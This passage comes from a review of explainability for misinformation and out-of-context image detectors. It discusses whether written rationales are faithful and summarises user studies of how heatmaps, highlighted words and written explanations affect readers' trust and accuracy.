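The first rationale may have included only one of two sufficient reasons for the model's output, so the second result doesn't prove that the rationale was false. The experiment needs control edits, as heatmap tests do.

MIC's dataset nearly provides this test, because each claim has an original picture and a copy with one changed detail. With familiar details, MIC usually gives the two pictures different verdicts, and it identifies the right type of change for 89.8% of the edited copies. Together, these results and the control using AI-generated pictures are better evidence of faithfulness than any similarity score. The evidence would be even stronger if Zeng and colleagues had counted how often the verdict and the reason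 changed together within a pair.

None of this shows that the written reasoning influenced the verdict. One could test that by keeping the picture the same but changing the reasoning, for example by replacing "the poster is from 2014" with "the poster is from 1951", and then letting the model continue. If it still answered "inconsistent", the sentence about the date probably had little effect.

### Reasons that a reader can check

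Even without such tests, rationales have an advantage over heatmaps because they can describe a mismatch. For the Broadway picture, a rationale can state that the World Cup poster advertises an event 63 years after the date in the caption. Anyone can check this, and if it is correct, the picture doesn't show what the caption claims, regardless of what the detector relied on.

That may be enough for a fact-checker who wants to know about one post, but not for someone deciding whether to trust the detector on thousands of others. A detector that recognises AI editing and then writes good explanations would do well on edited images but fail on misleading photographs that nobody had edited.

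A rationale's claims also affect how easily a reader can check it. In five of the 30 failures that Zeng and colleagues examined, MIC described something that wasn't in the picture, which a reader can notice by looking. A reader would find it harder to notice that a uniform belongs to a different country from the one named. MIC has no search tool and relies on what the model learned in training, which Zeng and colleagues warn may be incomplete or out of date.

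## What explanations do for the people who read them

Suppose a moderator sees the verdict "fake" on the flood post with a heatmap beside it. The heatmap should make the moderator more willing to accept the verdict if it is right and more willing to reject it if it is wrong. Deletion tests can't show whether it does, because they involve no readers. To find out, researchers have to give some people the verdict alone and others the verdict with an explanation, and compare how well the two groups judge the posts.

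### Accepting correct verdicts and rejecting wrong ones

Suppose a detector judges 100 posts and gets 80 right. These are invented counts for readers who see the verdict alone or with one of two explanations:

| | Verdict alone | With explanation A | With explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Correct verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 70 | 68 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
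| All verdicts accepted, out of 100 | 72 | 84 | 72 |
| Posts judged correctly, out of 100 | 76 | 76 | 84 |

Explanation A raises readers' trust, and they accept 12 more of the detector's verdicts. Six of those verdicts are correct and six are wrong, so joint accuracy (the accuracy of readers and detector together) stays at 76%. Explanation B doesn't change readers' trust or the number of verdicts they accept, but they make eight more correct judgements because they are better at telling which verdicts to accept.

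In general, if the detector is right on a share $a$ of posts, and readers accept a share $c$ of its correct verdicts and $w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = a\,c + (1-a)(1-w).$$

It is also useful to compare readers' accuracy with the detector's own. A reader who accepted every verdict here would score 80%, more than readers score with explanation A. Blind trust can therefore improve accuracy when the detector is better than the reader, although the reader learns nothing about when the detector fails.

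### Highlighted words

In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2021), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers review news stories until each had shared 12 they believed to be true. The detectors used only text. One group had no AI help, and another could open the detector's verdict and confidence. Three more groups also got explanations: a heatmap of words based on attention weights, charts of how much each article and source counted, or both. The researchers arranged the stories so that one verdict in four was wrong.

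Without AI, 68% of the stories people shared were true. This rose to 75% when people saw the AI's verdict and all the explanations, but that was not significantly better than with the verdict alone.

The heatmap of words reduced trust. People who saw it agreed with the detector on 51% of stories, compared with about 70% in the other groups. They estimated its accuracy at 46%, when it was 75%. Mohseni and colleagues consider the loss of trust appropriate because the heatmap showed that the detector relied on keywords.

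That reading needs caution because the agreement rate combines right and wrong verdicts, so it can't show whether the verdicts people rejected were the wrong ones. Verdicts that participants never opened also counted against agreement, so some of the drop may come from people who had stopped looking. The heatmap also didn't help people predict the detector's next verdict. With it, they guessed correctly 55% of the time, little better than chance, and no kind of explanation did significantly better than the verdict alone.

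A master's thesis by Yao (2026), *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, does separate the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Seventy participants each judged 25 short news items before and after seeing the AI's verdict. For a given item, some saw only the verdict, while others also saw words highlighted by their SHAP values, either all at once or in sequence. A fourth version added a cue meant to discourage people from agreeing with wrong verdicts. This experiment also used only text.

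| | Verdict alone | All highlights at once | Highlights in sequence | In sequence, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct verdict | 192 of 210 | 191 of 210 | 198 of 210 | 184 of 210 |
| Disagreed with a wrong verdict | 55 of 140 | 54 of 140 | 58 of 140 | 67 of 140 |
| Final accuracy | 70.6% | 70.0% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| Rise in confidence, out of 100 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 4.6 |

The ordinary heatmap and the verdict alone led to almost identical judgements, but confidence rose more with the heatmap. Participants without AI help scored 73.4%. Participants had little to gain from the advice, since the verdicts were right only 60% of the time and their own first answers were right about 74% of the time.

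Showing the highlights in sequence seems to work better, but the difference could be due to chance, based on Yao's statistical models. The cue may also have a drawback, because people agreed with fewer correct verdicts when they saw it.

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) also studied explanations for automated fact-checking. They call the benefits modest and conclude that no single explanation fits all.

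*When classification accuracy is not enough* (Przybyla and Soto, 2021) describes a browser extension that scores the credibility of a news text and explains the score with interactive visualisations. In user studies, people judged credibility significantly more accurately, and more confidently, after using the tool. But the tool provides the score and the explanation together, so this before-and-after comparison can't show which of them helped. Participants also seemed to find a simple classifier based on writing style easier to interpret than a neural network, although the neural network performed better on the test data.

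In *How level of explanation detail affects human performance in interpretable intelligent systems* (2021), Linder, Mohseni and colleagues had participants assess news statements and learn to predict an AI system's output. According to Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (2024), more detailed explanations helped people understand the system but took more of their time and attention.

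### Written explanations

Schmitt and colleagues ran an experiment with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Each person judged eight news articles before and after seeing a truthfulness rating that supposedly came from an AI system. One group saw only the rating, a second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a short written explanation. The explanations covered only the text.

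Highlights and written explanations both significantly increased crowdworkers' trust, even though there was no working detector behind the ratings. The researchers added the highlights themselves, and people also wrote the explanations, so neither could be faithful to a detector's reasoning.

Across all versions, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% once they saw the system's output. This was above the system's own 75%, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. Journalists' accuracy barely changed, going from 88% to 89%. Written explanations helped crowdworkers most and brought them close to the journalists. But each version had only 8 to 10 journalists, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two groups.

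Two of the eight ratings were wrong on purpose. Both groups followed these less often than the correct ones, but crowdworkers followed them more than journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations can also lead to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. The study used clearly true or clearly false articles for the two wrong ratings to make the errors easier to spot, so a real detector's errors may be harder to notice.

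*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) describes the same risk with explanations written by a language model.

Two explanations can also contradict each other. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of a claim's wording and of its social context, such as who had shared it. When the two agreed, people detected misinformation more accurately than with either one alone, at least in the first of two experiments. When they conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. The claims were text, but the same conflict could easily arise in an image-and-text system such as MMRGV, whose three rationales may disagree.

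### Experiments with images and captions

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on out-of-context images, based on the judgements of about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions, then got either no correction, links to sources, a written fact-check, or a chatbot that questioned them about the picture and its source before giving a verdict.

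The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true from false claims by about a tenth of a standard deviation compared with no correction. The written fact-check had less than half that effect, and the difference could be due to chance. A week later, the chatbot's advantage had gone, and its users' scores had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to people who got no correction, although this decline was only borderline significant.

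The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation, because nobody saw a verdict without one. The corrections were also meant to be right, so it can't show whether people would reject a wrong one.

An earlier test of SNIFFER, the system whose checks the chatbot imitates, has the same gap. Jaidka and colleagues report that people who had mistaken an out-of-context image for a real one changed their answer in 87% of cases after reading SNIFFER's explanation. This figure can't separate better judgment from simple trust, because a reader who believed everything SNIFFER produced would have changed their answer in every case.

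*COVE* (2025) measured how confident participants were in their answers. They saw an image with a caption already known to be out of context, and judged whether new captions for the image were accurate. With SNIFFER's explanation, the share of answers they gave with high confidence rose from 16.3% to 30.7%, and the share they gave without confidence fell from 45.9% to 14.8%. Higher confidence is useful only if the answers are also more often right, as the word-heatmap experiment with 70 participants shows.

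Other evaluations don't test people's judgement of the post. In *CMIE* (2025), raters saw an image, its caption and the true-or-false label, then scored the model's justification from 1 to 5 for how thorough and convincing it was. They already had the label, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust it.

None of the experiments described so far showed people a heatmap over a photograph, so its effects have to be inferred from the results for highlighted words. The lack of improvement probably applies to heatmaps too, since image patches are harder to interpret than words, but the loss of trust may not. Mohseni and colleagues' participants could see that the detector was picking out keywords, whereas a highlighted face or shop sign looks like a sensible thing to examine, however the detector used it.

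Results for written explanations should carry over better, because readers still have sentences to assess. But the photograph may affect how much readers believe a claim before they see the explanation. Jaidka and colleagues cite research in which people found false claims more credible with a picture than without one, and a written rebuttal reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

### Developers, fact-checkers and the public

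A developer looking for shortcuts can examine many posts and retrain the detector. The best evidence for heatmaps is for this use, although it doesn't come from fake news. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. After the students saw LIME's image maps, the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

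Snow is an easy shortcut to recognise, and it involves only one input. A developer would find it harder to see from a heatmap that a detector had memorised one outlet's style of photograph. Experts can also misread explanations. Yao cites a 2020 study in which data scientists sometimes trusted SHAP and a similar tool too much and misused them. A developer can check an alignment score without a reader study by plotting it against the labels, as the FND-CLIP researchers did.

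A fact-checker must decide which posts to investigate and where to start. The most relevant measure would be how many false posts a fact-checker confirms in an hour, with and without the explanation, but none of the experiments above measured this. The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment judged both kinds of explanation more useful than the rating alone, but their accuracy hardly changed.

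According to *Show Me the Work* (2025), fact-checkers want explanations that trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence and indicate uncertainty. A heatmap can suggest which sign or face to look up, but it provides no source. An alignment score could help sort a queue of posts.

A member of the public usually sees one verdict and has no record of the detector's past errors. For this reader, the evidence favours written explanations over highlighted words, as long as the verdict is right. None of these experiments tested an alignment score on readers. Simply linking to sources may sometimes be enough. In Jaidka and colleagues' experiment, links reduced people's willingness to share false posts about as much as the written fact-check or the chatbot did.
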